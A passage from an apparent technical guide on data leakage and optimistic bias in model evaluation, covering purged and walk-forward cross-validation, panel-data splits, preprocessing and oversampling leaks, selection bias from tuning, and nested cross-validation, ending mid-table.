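Combinatorial purged cross-validation tests on several blocks at once, in every possible combination. With six blocks and two of them tested at a time, there are 15 combinations. Each block is tested five times, by models trained on different data, and the results can be assembled into five complete simulated histories. This gives the modeller a range of outcomes instead of the single number from ordinary cross-validation. But the modeller has to fit 15 models, each on only four of the six blocks, minus the gaps. The five histories are also far from independent, because they cover the same period and their models have overlapping training sets.

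*Interpretable Hypothesis-Driven Trading* (2025) summarises a 2024 comparison of these methods, which found that the combinatorial version limited overfitting better. The 2025 paper adds that walk-forward evaluation is still the industry standard for realistic trading simulations.

### Why no scheme gives everything

Ideally, each model would train on most of the data, the tests would cover most of the data, and the training data would be earlier than the test data. Li proves that these three aims conflict, mainly through a short counting argument.

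Take a series of T rows and let p be the earliest row that any model is tested on. The tests can cover at most the T − p + 1 rows from p onwards. The model tested on row p can train only on the p − 1 rows before it. These two numbers add up to T. So if α is the share of the data in the smallest training set and β is the share covered by tests, then

α + β ≤ 1.

For example, a scheme that tests on 80% of a series must train at least one model on 20% or less. Any scheme that exceeds this limit trains on future data. If Λ is the largest share of the data that any one model trains on from after its first test row, the limit becomes α + β ≤ 1 + Λ, for any data and any model.

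Li shows that the harm from training on future data depends on how close those rows are to the test rows. If the loss never exceeds M in absolute value, the resulting bias at a test row is at most 2M times a coefficient that measures how strongly the series up to that row depends on the part beyond the gap. When dependence within the series fades quickly over time, a short gap makes this coefficient small, however many later rows the model trains on.

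In a simulation, Li generated 3,000 days of random returns and tried to predict the sum of the next 20 returns from four moving averages of past returns. The model was a nearest-neighbour rule that used only the single closest training row. Nothing in the data is predictable, so the correlation between predictions and outcomes should be zero. The table shows the average correlation over eight runs and the number of training rows each scheme allows in a series of this length.

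| Scheme | Training rows per model | Share of data tested | Trains on later data | Correlation (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 20% held out, with gap | 2,380 | 20% | No | 0.044 (0.028) |
| Expanding walk-forward, ten blocks, with gap | 1,480 to 2,830 | 50% | No | 0.017 (0.015) |
| Rolling walk-forward, same blocks | 1,480 | 50% | No | not tested |
| 5-fold, shuffled rows | 2,400 | 100% | Yes | 0.318 (0.012) |
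| 5-fold, consecutive blocks | 2,400 | 100% | Yes | 0.004 (0.012) |
| 5-fold, purged | 2,360 to 2,380 | 100% | Yes | 0.000 (0.012) |
| Combinatorial, two of six blocks, purged | 1,920 to 1,980 | 100% | Yes | not tested |

Shuffling produced a correlation of 0.32 from pure noise, which many traders would mistake for an extraordinary discovery. The moving averages barely change from one day to the next, so the training row most similar to a test row is often the day before or after it, and the two rows' labels share 19 of their 20 returns. When Li removed the training rows closest in time to each test row in another run of the simulation, the correlation fell from 0.34 with no gap to 0.13 with a gap of two days on each side, 0.04 with six days and zero with fourteen.

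Keeping the blocks consecutive removed almost all the inflation here. Purging then made no measurable difference, because only rows near the edge of a 600-day block have close neighbours in the training set. Purging matters more when the blocks are short or the horizon is long. *KellyBoost*, for instance, tests single rows during its search for settings, so every test row is at the edge of its block.

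The nearest-neighbour rule is also an extreme choice, and shuffling would inflate the score less for a model less prone to memorising. The small positive scores from the held-out block and the walk-forward test could be due to chance. The held-out block has the largest standard error because it tests on the fewest rows.

### Many units observed over the same years

In panel data, the same units (people, firms, shares or regions) appear at several dates. Splitting the rows at random puts the same units and dates in both the training and test sets. *On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data* (Cerqua, Letta and Pinto, 2024) compares four ways to split such data, using US counties as an example.

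| Split | On both sides | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|
| Random rows | Counties and years | None |
| By county | Years | Estimating outcomes for counties that lack data |
| By state | Years | The same, when neighbouring counties are alike |
| By year | Counties | Forecasting later years for the same counties |

Whether an overlap between training and test data is a leak depends on what the model is for. If it will forecast next year's income in counties from the training set, testing it on those counties is realistic. If it will estimate income where nobody has collected the figures, it needs a test on counties outside the training set, but the training and test data can cover the same years. A lender that wants to score new customers next year needs a test set with both new customers and a later period. Cerqua and colleagues also mention this stricter split, but warn that it may be too restrictive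 for some purposes.

In a test on 3,058 counties from 2000 to 2019, random forests predicted whether personal income per head would fall. Those with leakage from the future had an average AUC of 0.759, compared with 0.708 for those without. For 2009, during the Great Recession, the averages were 0.692 with leakage and 0.442 without, which is worse than guessing. The models with leakage had trained on some counties' results for 2009, so they had already learned that incomes fell that year, while the others had trained only on earlier years.

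These gaps reflect more than the split, because Cerqua and colleagues count a forecasting model as leaky if it was split in any way other than by year or if it used predictors from the same year as the outcome, such as that year's unemployment. They report no significance tests for the differences. However, the result for 2009 fits the mechanism well, because knowing the future should help most when there is a sudden shock.

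Separating the counties had a smaller effect. The random forests and boosted trees scored worst when whole states were held out, which suggests that data from one county helps predict nearby counties even when no county is in both the training and test sets.

The same rules apply to cross-validation inside the training set. Most packages assign rows to folds at random by default, which can break these rules. Routines for time series, such as TimeSeriesSplit in the Python library scikit-learn, expect a single series, so they do not suit panels. With panel data, the modeller should assign whole dates to folds, so that all units from one date stay together.

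### The dispute over ordinary cross-validation

Some statisticians consider ordinary k-fold cross-validation acceptable for certain time series, even with shuffled rows. *A note on the validity of cross-validation* (Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo, 2018) shows that it is valid for purely autoregressive models, which predict a series from its own past values, as long as the models' errors are uncorrelated. They are uncorrelated, for example, when the model includes enough past values to capture how the series depends on its history. Neighbouring rows may still have similar inputs, but the part of the outcome that the model can't explain is unrelated from row to row, so memorising a neighbour doesn't help. According to R-bloggers' *cross validation for time series* (2016), the result covers any model whose predictors are lagged values of the outcome, including many machine learning methods.

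A modeller can check the condition with a Ljung–Box test, which looks for correlation between errors at different times. Caceres and Hyndman's *CVar {forecast}*, a function for the statistical language R, runs the test together with this kind of cross-validation. According to Quantargo's *k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model*, a significant result means the cross-validated error may be too low and should not be used.

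The 20-day returns fail this condition because forecasts made on neighbouring days share 19 days of returns, so their errors tend to be correlated. Li's simulation therefore doesn't contradict Bergmeir and colleagues. *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation* (2025), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, challenges their result more directly. It shows that cross-validation is still biased in general for two kinds of model that researchers had often treated as safe. The first is vector autoregressions, which predict several series from their joint past. The second is models whose errors follow a martingale-like structure, which roughly means that past data don't predict the errors.

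The other objection is that real series change. Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes*, simulated series whose behaviour shifts slowly and compared eight schemes for estimating a model's error. Each scheme used the first 80% of a series, and Schnaubelt checked its estimate against the model's actual error on the last 20%. The main experiment used 1,000 series of 10,000 rows for each kind of change.

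For linear regression on stable series, shuffled cross-validation gave the most accurate estimates. Estimates from expanding walk-forward evaluation had a 13% higher mean squared error. When the link between past and future values weakened steadily, by 10% over the series, shuffled cross-validation had twice the error of expanding walk-forward. When the average level of the series drifted at random, shuffled cross-validation had about two and a half times the error of expanding walk-forward, but cross-validation with consecutive blocks was almost as accurate as walk-forward.

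Cross-validation did better than forward testing when the series moved through regular cycles, presumably because the future resembled parts of the past. It also did better on series with fewer than about 2,000 rows, even with the steady 10% weakening, because the extra training data mattered more than the drift. With very strong drift, a single test on the last 10% of the data was the most accurate, since only the most recent rows still resembled the future.

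Schnaubelt also tested the schemes on S&P 500 shares from 1990 to 2015, predicting whether a share would beat that day's median return. For random forests, shuffled cross-validation understated the error rate by 0.89 percentage points and consecutive blocks by 0.41. The forward schemes also understated it slightly, the best by 0.17. Such models are typically right about 54% of the time, so the 0.89-point understatement from shuffling is more than a fifth of their advantage over guessing.

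An embargo removes the resemblance between neighbouring rows, but training on later years still exposes the model to the conditions of the test period. Li therefore recommends purged cross-validation for comparing models when the process seems stable, and expanding walk-forward evaluation for estimating live performance or when conditions may change.

*KellyBoost* chooses its settings and features on data from February 2003 to December 2012. In this stage it uses training rows on both sides of each test row, with a purge and an embargo. It then freezes the settings and measures performance once, moving only forward in time, from January 2013 to July 2026. Every 21 trading days it refits the model on all rows whose outcomes are known by that date.

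## Preparing features without using held-out data

A correct split does not help if the modeller prepares the features on the whole dataset first. Every transformation, such as the column means or the list of features to keep, has to come from the training rows and then apply unchanged to the held-out rows. As Moscovich and Rosset (2019), in *On the cross-validation bias due to unsupervised preprocessing*, stress, cross-validation has to repeat this from scratch for every split. The same goes for each window in walk-forward evaluation. Most machine-learning libraries can automate this. In scikit-learn, for example:

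```python
model = make_pipeline(
    SimpleImputer(strategy="median"),   # fill in missing values
    StandardScaler(),                   # rescale each column
    SelectKBest(k=25),                  # keep the 25 best features
    LogisticRegression(),
)
scores = cross_val_score(model, X, y, cv=folds, scoring="roc_auc")
```

`folds` holds the splits, which can be random, grouped or purged. For each split, `cross_val_score` fits a fresh copy of the whole pipeline on the training rows and scores it on the test rows. If the modeller had already rescaled `X` or selected its columns using all the rows, the same call would return a leaky score without any warning.

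*Data Leakage in Notebooks* (Yang, Brower-Sinning and colleagues, 2022) gives a way to tell which steps can leak if they come before the split. Steps that combine several rows, such as computing a mean, can leak, while those that work on one row at a time, such as dividing a borrower's debt by their income, are safe.

### Scaling and filling in missing values

Scaling and simple imputation (filling in missing values) use the held-out inputs but not the labels. The main danger arises when a series has a trend, as in Lones's example. For example, a series might rise from 100 to 200 in the training period and from 200 to 300 in the test period, and the modeller might rescale it using its minimum and maximum.

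| Minimum and maximum taken from | Training values become | Test values become |
|---|---|---|
| All rows | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1 |
| Training rows | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 |

In the first version, the training values fill only the lower half of the scale, so a neural network with outputs between 0 and 1 could predict values up to 300. With the correct scaling, the same network could not predict values above 200.

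Test values between 1 and 2 are correct, though they may look like a mistake. They show that the model has to extrapolate beyond its training data, which some models can't do under either scaling. A decision tree, for example, predicts averages of training outcomes, so it would never predict a value above 200. A common remedy is to predict the change from one day to the next, which may stay in a similar range while the series climbs.

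Filling a missing value in dated records with the last known value is safe, but filling it with the next value, or interpolating between the two, uses future information. Processing the training and test periods separately doesn't prevent this, because the later value may lie in the same period.

Scaling matters much less for unordered rows, because each row in a thousand-row dataset has only a thousandth of the weight in a column's mean. Roth and *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* both found average effects close to zero.

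### Why ignoring the labels is not always safe

*The Elements of Statistical Learning*, the textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, makes one exception to the rule by allowing modellers to screen features before cross-validation if the screening ignores the labels, for example by keeping the 1,000 features with the highest variance. The practice is common. Moscovich and Rosset looked at 20 articles with cross-validated predictions that *Science* published over a year and a half, and found that seven had applied some label-free step to the whole dataset before cross-validation. They also show that such steps can make a score too good or too bad.

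Grouping rare categories using the whole dataset can make held-out results too good. For example, a model might predict an outcome from a category alone, using the average outcome of that category's training rows. The modeller first merges every category that appears only once in the dataset into a "rare" group, for which the model predicts zero, the overall average. A held-out row counts towards its own category, so a single matching training row is enough to keep that category out of the rare group. A new case with only one matching row in the dataset would be put in the rare group.

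With C equally common categories, n training rows, one held-out row and no noise, the held-out error differs from the true error by

−(n/C) × (1 − 1/C)ⁿ,

in units where the category averages have a variance of 1. For 20 categories and 20 training rows, the held-out error comes to 0.36 and the true error to 0.72, so the leak hides half of the error.

Selecting features by variance had the opposite effect in Moscovich and Rosset's simulations. An extreme value in a held-out row raises the variance of its column, which makes the modeller more likely to select that column. The selected columns therefore tend to have more extreme values in the held-out rows than in new data, and extreme values magnify the effect of any error in the model's coefficients. With 100 or 1,000 features and between 15 and 150 training rows, the held-out error was always too high. In one setting with 20 to 25 training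 rows, a modeller relying on the held-out error would have rejected the fitted model in favour of always predicting zero, although the fitted model was better on new data.

In all their realistic examples, the bias disappears as the number of rows grows while the number of features stays fixed. In a simplified version of the variance example, the bias is roughly proportional to the number of features divided by the number of training rows. This fits the near-zero averages in ordinary tables, which typically have far more rows than features. It also means those averages are weak evidence about the bias in genetics or brain imaging.

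### Choosing features by their relation to the outcome

Selecting features using held-out labels is more dangerous, because it can produce a good score even when the features are unrelated to the labels. Yang and colleagues demonstrated this with 200 cases, 10,000 columns of random numbers and random yes-or-no labels. They kept the 25 columns most closely related to the labels across all 200 cases before splitting the data and training a model. The model reached 76% accuracy on the test set, although no model could do better than 50% on new cases.

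The correlation between a random column and the labels is zero on average, but with 200 cases its standard deviation is about 0.07. Around 45 of the 10,000 columns will therefore have a correlation above 0.2 or below −0.2, and selection picks the strongest of these. Because the correlations were calculated with the test rows included, the chance matches hold there too. Selection on the training rows alone would also find chance matches, but they would not carry over to the test rows, and the score would be about 50%.

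Gene-expression datasets have similar dimensions, with thousands of genes and often fewer than 100 tissue samples. Around 2001, several studies reported that two or three genes could classify tumours almost perfectly. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, reanalysed two of the datasets. One covers 2,000 genes in 62 samples of colon tissue, 40 of them from tumours. The other covers 7,129 genes in 72 samples from two types of leukaemia. They built a linear classifier one gene at a time and estimated its error in two ways.

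| Dataset | Genes selected once, using all samples | Genes selected again in each fold |
|---|---|---|
| Colon | 6.5% | about 15% |
| Leukaemia | 0% | about 5% |

The comparison is not exact. The first column gives the leave-one-out error with three genes. The second gives the error from 10-fold cross-validation, with more than seven genes for the colon data. The errors in the second column may also be slightly too low, because the researchers had already used all the samples to narrow each list to 400 genes.

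In a further experiment, the researchers shuffled the colon labels 20 times, so that the genes had no real connection to them, and used a support vector machine, another type of classifier. When they selected 128 genes using all samples, the average error was still close to zero. When they repeated the selection inside each fold, the estimated error was between 40% and 45%, as expected when no gene can predict the labels.

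Repeating the selection in each fold usually produces different lists of genes. This is acceptable because cross-validation here estimates how well the whole procedure works, including its choice of genes. The final model uses the list that the same procedure picks from all the training data.

### Target encoding

Target encoding, which replaces a category with the average outcome of its rows, puts labels into a feature. If a category has c rows and the modeller averages over all of them, a held-out row's label has a weight of 1/c in that row's own feature. Changing that label from 0 to 1 raises the feature by 0.5 in a category of two rows but by only 0.02 in a category of fifty. Many encoders pull the averages of small categories towards the overall average, which reduces this weight. *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* measured inflation that shrinks as categories grow, as the formula implies,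 but more slowly than 1/c once categories have more than about ten rows.

The modeller can safely encode each test row with the average label for its category in the training rows, or with the overall training average if the category is new. If a training row's own label is included in its category average, the model learns to rely too heavily on the feature and does worse on test rows, whose encodings don't include their own labels.

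Leaving out each training row's own label creates a subtler problem. If two of the four borrowers in a category defaulted, the feature is 1/3 for each defaulter, because one of the other three borrowers defaulted, and 2/3 for each borrower who repaid. A flexible model can learn this reversed pattern, which doesn't exist in the test rows.

Encoding each training row with averages from other folds avoids most of this. CatBoost, a library for building tree models, instead puts the rows in a random order and encodes each one using only the rows before it. If the rows are dated, the average should include only outcomes already known at the time of prediction.

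### Oversampling a rare class

The simplest way to oversample a rare class is to copy its rows. The best-known method, SMOTE, instead creates synthetic rows by interpolating between two similar rows of that class:

x_new = xᵢ + λ(xⱼ − xᵢ),

where λ is a random number between 0 and 1. If the modeller does this before the split, a synthetic training row can lie very close to the test row that helped to produce it, and has the same label. Some synthetic rows also land in the test set, close to real rows in the training set.

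*Overly Optimistic Prediction Results on Imbalanced Data* (Vandewiele, Dehaene and colleagues, 2020) shows how much oversampling before the split can distort a field's results. It examines studies that used a public dataset of 300 pregnancies, 38 of which ended early, to predict premature birth from electrical recordings of the uterus. Many reported near-perfect results. Vandewiele and colleagues suspected that 11 of the studies had oversampled before the split, and rebuilt their methods.

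Seven of the 11 had reported AUCs, which ranged from 0.89 to 0.99. The rebuilt versions came close to these figures only when Vandewiele and colleagues oversampled before splitting the data. When they oversampled after the split, the AUCs of all 11 methods fell to between 0.47 and 0.62, and several were no better than guessing. They did not use the original code in this comparison and had to fill in some missing details, so the order of steps in the original studies is an inference. It is a strong one, because they filled in those details as favourably as they could and still found no other way to get near the published scores.

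They also tested SMOTE on 10,000 random points with random labels, 10% of them positive. Applying SMOTE before the split gave an AUC of 0.95, while applying it after the split gave 0.48.

*The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy* (Roy, 2026) audits a popular dataset of 7,043 telephone customers, 27% of whom had cancelled their contracts. Published studies of this dataset often report accuracies above 95%. Roy trained ten types of model with 15 random seeds and measured the F1 score for customers who left. F1 combines the share of leavers that a model identifies (recall) with the share of its predicted leavers who actually left (precision).

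| Order of steps | With SMOTE | With class weighting |
|---|---|---|
| Split first | 0.579 | 0.570 |
| Split last | 0.839 | 0.572 |

Class weighting makes errors on the rare class count for more in training and adds no rows. In those runs, only the scaling used held-out data, and it made no difference. Roy's headline figure, an inflation of 13.1 percentage points, is the average of the two columns, and the rise for SMOTE alone is 26 points.

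Roy found that 36.6% of the synthetic training rows had at least one parent in the test set, which is about what chance would produce. Each parent has an 80% chance of being in the training set, so the chance that at least one is in the test set is 1 − 0.8², or 36%.

However, leakage into the training set doesn't explain all of the 26 points. Oversampling before the split also raises the share of leavers in the test set from 27% to 50%, and F1 rises with the share of positives even if the model stays the same. For example, a model that catches 80% of leavers and wrongly flags 27% of other customers has an F1 of 0.63 on the real mix of customers and 0.77 on the balanced one. Logistic regression's F1 rose from 0.63 to 0.78 in Roy's experiment, so the change in the test set might account for nearly all of its gain. Tree ensembles and the neural network gained 23 to 30 points, which is harder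 to explain this way.

The AUC is a better measure here because it does not depend on the class balance. It rose by an average of 0.054 across the SMOTE and class-weighting runs. If class weighting contributed nothing, as the F1 scores suggest, the increase for SMOTE alone was about 0.11. Some of that increase could still come from synthetic test rows that are easier to classify than real ones.

The remedy is to split the data first, then oversample only the training rows, leaving the test set with its original mix of classes. Scikit-learn's pipeline cannot add rows, but the pipeline in its companion library, imbalanced-learn, can, and it oversamples only during fitting. Class weighting avoids the problem, and in Roy's correct pipelines it performed about as well as SMOTE.

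### How to find these leaks

The most direct check is to rerun the evaluation on the same splits, fitting every preparatory step only on the training rows of each fold. If a step had used held-out labels, the score will usually fall, as it did in the gene-expression data. Correcting a step that doesn't use labels may raise or lower the score. Both runs must be tested on the same real cases, or the comparison will have the same problem as the F1 scores above.

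Another check is to shuffle the labels before the first step and run the whole procedure. The score should drop to the level of guessing. This test exposes errors in feature selection, target encoding and oversampling, which can create an apparent signal from any labels. It misses a feature that records the outcome, because shuffling also breaks the link between that feature and the labels. *bioLeak* (2026), an R package, combines a permutation test with separate checks for duplicates, confounding and features that give away the target, because no single check is specific to leakage in every setting.

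A reader can check whether reported scores are arithmetically possible without having the code or the data. *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems* (2023) applies this check to the studies of premature birth. The dataset contains 38 premature births, so the share of them that a model detects across all folds together must be a multiple of 1/38. A reported figure that matches no such multiple suggests that the test data were not the original recordings.

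If the code is available, software can search it for leaks without running it. Yang and colleagues built an analyser that traces how data moves through a Python notebook and warns when a step that combines rows passes information from the test data into training. It also checks for test rows in the training set and for repeated use of the same test data.

The team checked 100 randomly chosen notebooks by hand to measure the analyser's accuracy. The analyser could process 94 of them and raised 41 warnings, 40 of which were correct, a precision of 97.6%. It found 40 of the 59 leaks, a recall of 67.8%. A warning is therefore very likely to be right, but the absence of warnings is weak evidence that a notebook has no leaks, since the analyser missed about a third of them. The team also made mistakes when checking by hand, and had to correct its first labels for seven of the 100 notebooks. In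 a collection of 107,603 notebooks, a leak in preparation typically occurred hundreds of lines before the training step it affected.

The analyser flagged leaks in preparation in 12.3% of those notebooks. Scaling was among the most common causes, so many of the warnings probably concern errors with little effect. When Yang and colleagues experimented with some of the notebooks, the accuracy often barely changed.

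*LeakageDetector* (2025) turns this analysis into a code editor plugin, and *LeakageDetector 2.0* (2025) adds suggested fixes for notebooks. Version 2.0 detects leakage with the original analyser, and its evaluation did not measure accuracy separately. *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* (Roth, 2026) reports a precision of 93% for a different analyser, by Drobnjaković, Subotić and Urban.

Roth's programming library is designed to prevent leakage. Its function for splitting the data also registers each part, and its training function rejects data that are unregistered or belong to the test set. This stops modellers from training on unsplit data, but not from altering the features by hand before the split. Roth has not yet tested whether the library reduces errors in practice.

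None of these tools can reconstruct how a dataset was processed before the modeller received it. Someone else has often already scaled, filtered or oversampled the data, so the modeller has to ask for the raw records or a full account of the processing.

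## Choosing among settings, models and random seeds

Trying many models and reporting the best result can inflate the score even when the modeller splits the data correctly and prepares the features inside each fold. Each score may be unbiased by itself, but the highest is usually partly due to luck.

### How far the best of K scores overshoots

Suppose K models have the same true accuracy μ, and model i has a measured accuracy of μ + sZᵢ. Here s is the standard error of a score, and the Zᵢ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The highest measured accuracy is then μ + s × max(Z₁, …, Z_K), which exceeds the true accuracy on average by

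s × m_K, where m_K = E[max(Z₁, …, Z_K)].

The factor m_K is 0.56 for two models, 1.54 for ten, 1.87 for twenty and 2.51 for a hundred. It grows slowly because the chance that a single draw exceeds t falls roughly as exp(−t²/2). K draws should therefore include about one above t when K × exp(−t²/2) = 1, which gives t = √(2 ln K). This approximation is close only for very large K, and for twenty models it gives 2.45 instead of 1.87.

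With 1,000 test cases and a true accuracy of 80%, s is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. The best of twenty equally good models will therefore appear about 2.4 points more accurate than it is. The table repeats this calculation for other cases, in percentage points.

| Models compared | 100 test cases | 1,000 test cases | 10,000 test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
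| 5 | 4.7 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 7.5 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 3.2 | 1.0 |

The excess depends more on the number of test cases than on the number of models. Increasing the number of models from 20 to 100 raises the excess by about a third, while cutting the number of test cases from 1,000 to 100 more than triples it.

The normal approximation overestimates the excess when the test set is tiny and the models are nearly perfect, because no score can exceed 100%. Viakhirev and colleagues simulated choosing among eight classifiers, each more than 95% accurate and tested on eight cases. For three such sets of classifiers, the approximation predicted an excess of 7.6 to 7.9 points, but the actual excess was 2.1 to 2.4.

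### Models that make the same mistakes

Modellers usually score all their candidates on the same cases, and a hard case tends to defeat most of them. The errors in the scores are then correlated. If every pair has correlation ρ, each error consists of a part common to all the models and a part of its own. The common part raises or lowers every score equally, so it has no influence on which model wins, and the expected excess falls to

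s × √(1 − ρ) × m_K.

A modeller can estimate this from how often the models disagree. For equally accurate models, s√(1 − ρ) equals √(d / 2n), where n is the number of test cases and d is the share of cases that one model in a pair gets right and the other gets wrong. If d is 6% in the example with twenty models, ρ is about 0.81 and the excess drops from 2.4 points to 1.0.

Viakhirev and colleagues measured the effect on a language model in eight configurations, which differed in the prompt and in how random the model's answers were. When all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, the winning score was on average 3.1 points above the true accuracy of the best configuration. It was 3.5 points above the winner's own true accuracy, because the configuration with the highest score was not always the most accurate one. When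 the researchers gave each configuration its own eight questions instead, the winning score was 18.9 points above the true accuracy of the best configuration. Scoring every candidate on the same cases therefore makes much better use of a limited test set.

The same paper proves an upper limit on the excess that does not assume normally distributed errors. If no two errors are negatively correlated, the excess is at most (K − 1)/K times the square root of the summed error variances, which is 5.4 points in the example with twenty models. In the simulations with shared test cases, the limit was typically 4.5 to 11.7 times the actual excess.

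### Separating luck from real differences

Candidates are rarely equally good, and some of the winner's lead is usually real. Suppose their true accuracies are normally distributed with standard deviation τ, and their errors are independent. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(τ² + s²), and the winner's expected lead over the average candidate is m_K × √(τ² + s²). The share of that lead due to luck is

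s² / (τ² + s²).

If τ and s are both 1.3 points, the best of twenty models leads the average by about 3.3 points. Half of that lead is luck, so the optimism is about 1.7 points, compared with 2.4 points when the models are equally good.

A modeller can estimate τ² by subtracting s² from the variance of the measured scores, or by subtracting s²(1 − ρ) if the models share test cases. If twenty scores vary no more than they would from noise alone, there is little reason to believe the winner is better than the rest. Scoring the winner again on untouched cases is a more direct check.

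If no unused cases remain for testing, a statistical correction can help. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) proposes one that gives valid conclusions about the winning candidate's true performance, however the candidates depend on one another. The correction adapts to the strength of the selection effect.

### When more tuning picks a worse model

A longer search makes the reported score less trustworthy without necessarily making the chosen model worse. If errors are normally distributed and the candidates are of the same general quality, the best-scoring of a hundred is still, on average, truly better than the best-scoring of twenty. But a search can also move towards candidates that score well mainly because they fit chance patterns in the validation data.

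Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, demonstrated this with artificial data, which let them compute each classifier's true error. They generated 1,000 datasets of 64 cases and trained a classifier on each. An optimiser adjusted the hyperparameters step by step to reduce the error in four-fold cross-validation. On average, the cross-validation error fell throughout the search, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose.

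They found the same pattern in 13 benchmark datasets, using two versions of a classifier based on the similarity between cases. The simple version has one setting for how quickly similarity fades with distance, and the flexible version has a separate setting for each feature. Making these settings equal reproduces the simple version, so the flexible version's best possible performance is at least as good. The flexible version had the better cross-validation score on 11 of the 13 datasets, but a higher test error on eight of those 11. On a heart-disease dataset with 170 training cases, the test error was 22.8% for the flexible version and 16.7% for the simple one. The flexible version was significantly better on only one dataset, which had 1,300 training cases.

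Cawley and Talbot conclude that low variance is at least as important as unbiasedness in a score used for selection. If a score is too pessimistic by the same amount for every candidate, the best candidate still ranks first, but noise in an unbiased score can put a worse one ahead. They suggest remedies such as tuning fewer settings, stopping the search early, penalising extreme settings and averaging over several good settings instead of keeping one.

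In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) reanalysed tuning runs from seven earlier studies to see how often a search replaced a setting with one that scored better in validation but worse on test data. They left out the 38.5% of runs in which the search never improved the test score by at least 0.001. Of the remaining runs, about 60% ended with no loss in test score from such a switch, and about 10% ended with a setting worse than the default or the first one tried. Some of the excluded runs may also have ended worse than they began, so the share of harmful searches could be higher.

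The problem varied greatly between the studies. One had almost none, while in two others more than half the runs lost some performance this way. In a closer analysis of 14,400 runs on ten datasets, three factors stood out:

- **Validation method.** Five repeats of five-fold cross-validation cut the odds of overtuning by 38% compared with a single validation set.
- **Amount of data.** Datasets of 5,000 rows had 47% lower odds than datasets of 500.
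- **Type of model.** The odds were about five times as high for CatBoost as for a regularised linear model.

Longer searches also raised the odds, but the effect levelled off. Repeated cross-validation also brought the reported score closer to test accuracy. For the linear model on 500 rows, the fitted gap between validation and test accuracy was 3.0 points with a single validation set and 0.2 points with repeated cross-validation.

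A search method can pick better settings yet produce more inflated validation scores. When the searches used AUC and a single validation set, drawing a new random split for each candidate improved the chosen setting's test result by about 0.006, but it also widened the gap between validation and test scores by 0.055. Using a different split for each candidate makes their validation errors less correlated, which inflates the best score further. But it also prevents one unrepresentative split from skewing the whole search.

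### Tuning on data without any signal

The clearest way to isolate the optimism from tuning is to use data with nothing to learn. In *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, Varma and Simon (2006) generated at least 1,000 datasets, each with 40 cases (20 per class) and 6,000 random features, so no classifier could have a true error below 50%. They tuned two types of classifier by cross-validation and recorded the lowest error found.

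| Classifier | Average lowest cross-validation error | True error | Datasets with an estimate below 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shrunken centroids | 37.8% | 50.0% | 18.5% |
| Support vector machine | 41.7% | 50.0% | 22.2% |

The abstract gives the last figure as 38% instead of 22.2%, without explanation. The averages are firmer evidence in any case. The bias came from trying many settings and keeping the lowest error. The feature-selection error described earlier did not cause it, because the support vector machine's features came from the training cases of each fold.

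Choosing between types of model adds to the problem. Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, tried 124 variants of ten classification methods on two gene-expression datasets after shuffling the labels. The median lowest error was 31% for colon cancer and 41% for prostate cancer. The colon result is less extreme than it looks because 40 of the 62 samples are tumours, so always predicting a tumour would be wrong only 35% of the time. Boulesteix and Strobl reject presenting only the best result and cite earlier advice to report the estimates for every method tried.

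With more data and fewer settings, the bias is usually much smaller. Cawley and Talbot tuned two hyperparameters on each of their 13 benchmark datasets, either once on all the data before running cross-validation or again within each fold. Tuning once gave a lower estimated error on every dataset, with a median difference of 0.2 percentage points and a maximum of 1.2. Even 0.2 points can matter in research papers, since the three classifiers Cawley and Talbot compared often differed by no more than that.

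### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation removes this bias by treating tuning as part of training. It has two loops:

1. Split the data into outer folds, and set one aside.
2. Split the remaining data into inner folds. Use them to score every candidate setting by ordinary cross-validation, and pick the best.
3. Train a model with that setting on all the data outside the outer fold.
4. Score this model once on the outer fold.
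5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each outer fold, and average the outer scores.

In scikit-learn, this takes two lines:

```python
search = GridSearchCV(model, settings, cv=inner, scoring="roc_auc")
scores = cross_val_score(search, X, y, cv=outer, scoring="roc_auc")
```

Here `model` should be the full pipeline, so that each inner fold repeats the feature preparation. After `search.fit(X, y)`, `search.best_score_` holds the winning inner score, which is optimistic and should not be reported as the result.

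The average outer score estimates the performance of the whole procedure, including the search, rather than that of one particular model. The selected settings may differ between outer folds, just as the selected genes may. To get the final model, the modeller runs the same search once more on all the data. Picking the model from the best outer fold would bring back the bias, and so would running nested cross-validation separately for ten algorithms and reporting only the best result. Any choice between algorithms therefore belongs in the inner loop.

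According to *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models*, the procedure that Varma and Simon tested is the same as one the statistician Mervyn Stone defined in a 1974 paper.

Varma and Simon's nested estimates of error were slightly too high. On data without signal, the estimated error for shrunken centroids was 54.2%, compared with a true error of 50%. With ten informative features, the estimate for the support vector machine was 35.3%, compared with 32.0%. They attribute both gaps to training on 39 cases instead of 40, but that cannot explain the gap on data without signal, where more training data would not help. A more likely cause is that removing one case leaves 19 in its own class and 20 in the other, which biases the classifier towards the other, wrong class. Larger outer folds with balanced classes would avoid this.

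The main drawback is the cost. Baygin and colleagues give the number of model fits as

K_o × (K_i × C + 1),

where K_o and K_i are the numbers of outer and inner folds and C is the number of candidate settings. With five folds in each loop and 50 settings, that is 1,255 fits, and the final search on all the data adds another 251. Ordinary cross-validation would need only those 251.

### Tuning inside past windows

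With dated records, the outer loop becomes a walk-forward evaluation, and the inner loop may use only data from before each test period. The table shows an example with data from 2015 to 2022.

| Round | Years used to compare settings | Years used to refit the chosen model | Year scored once |
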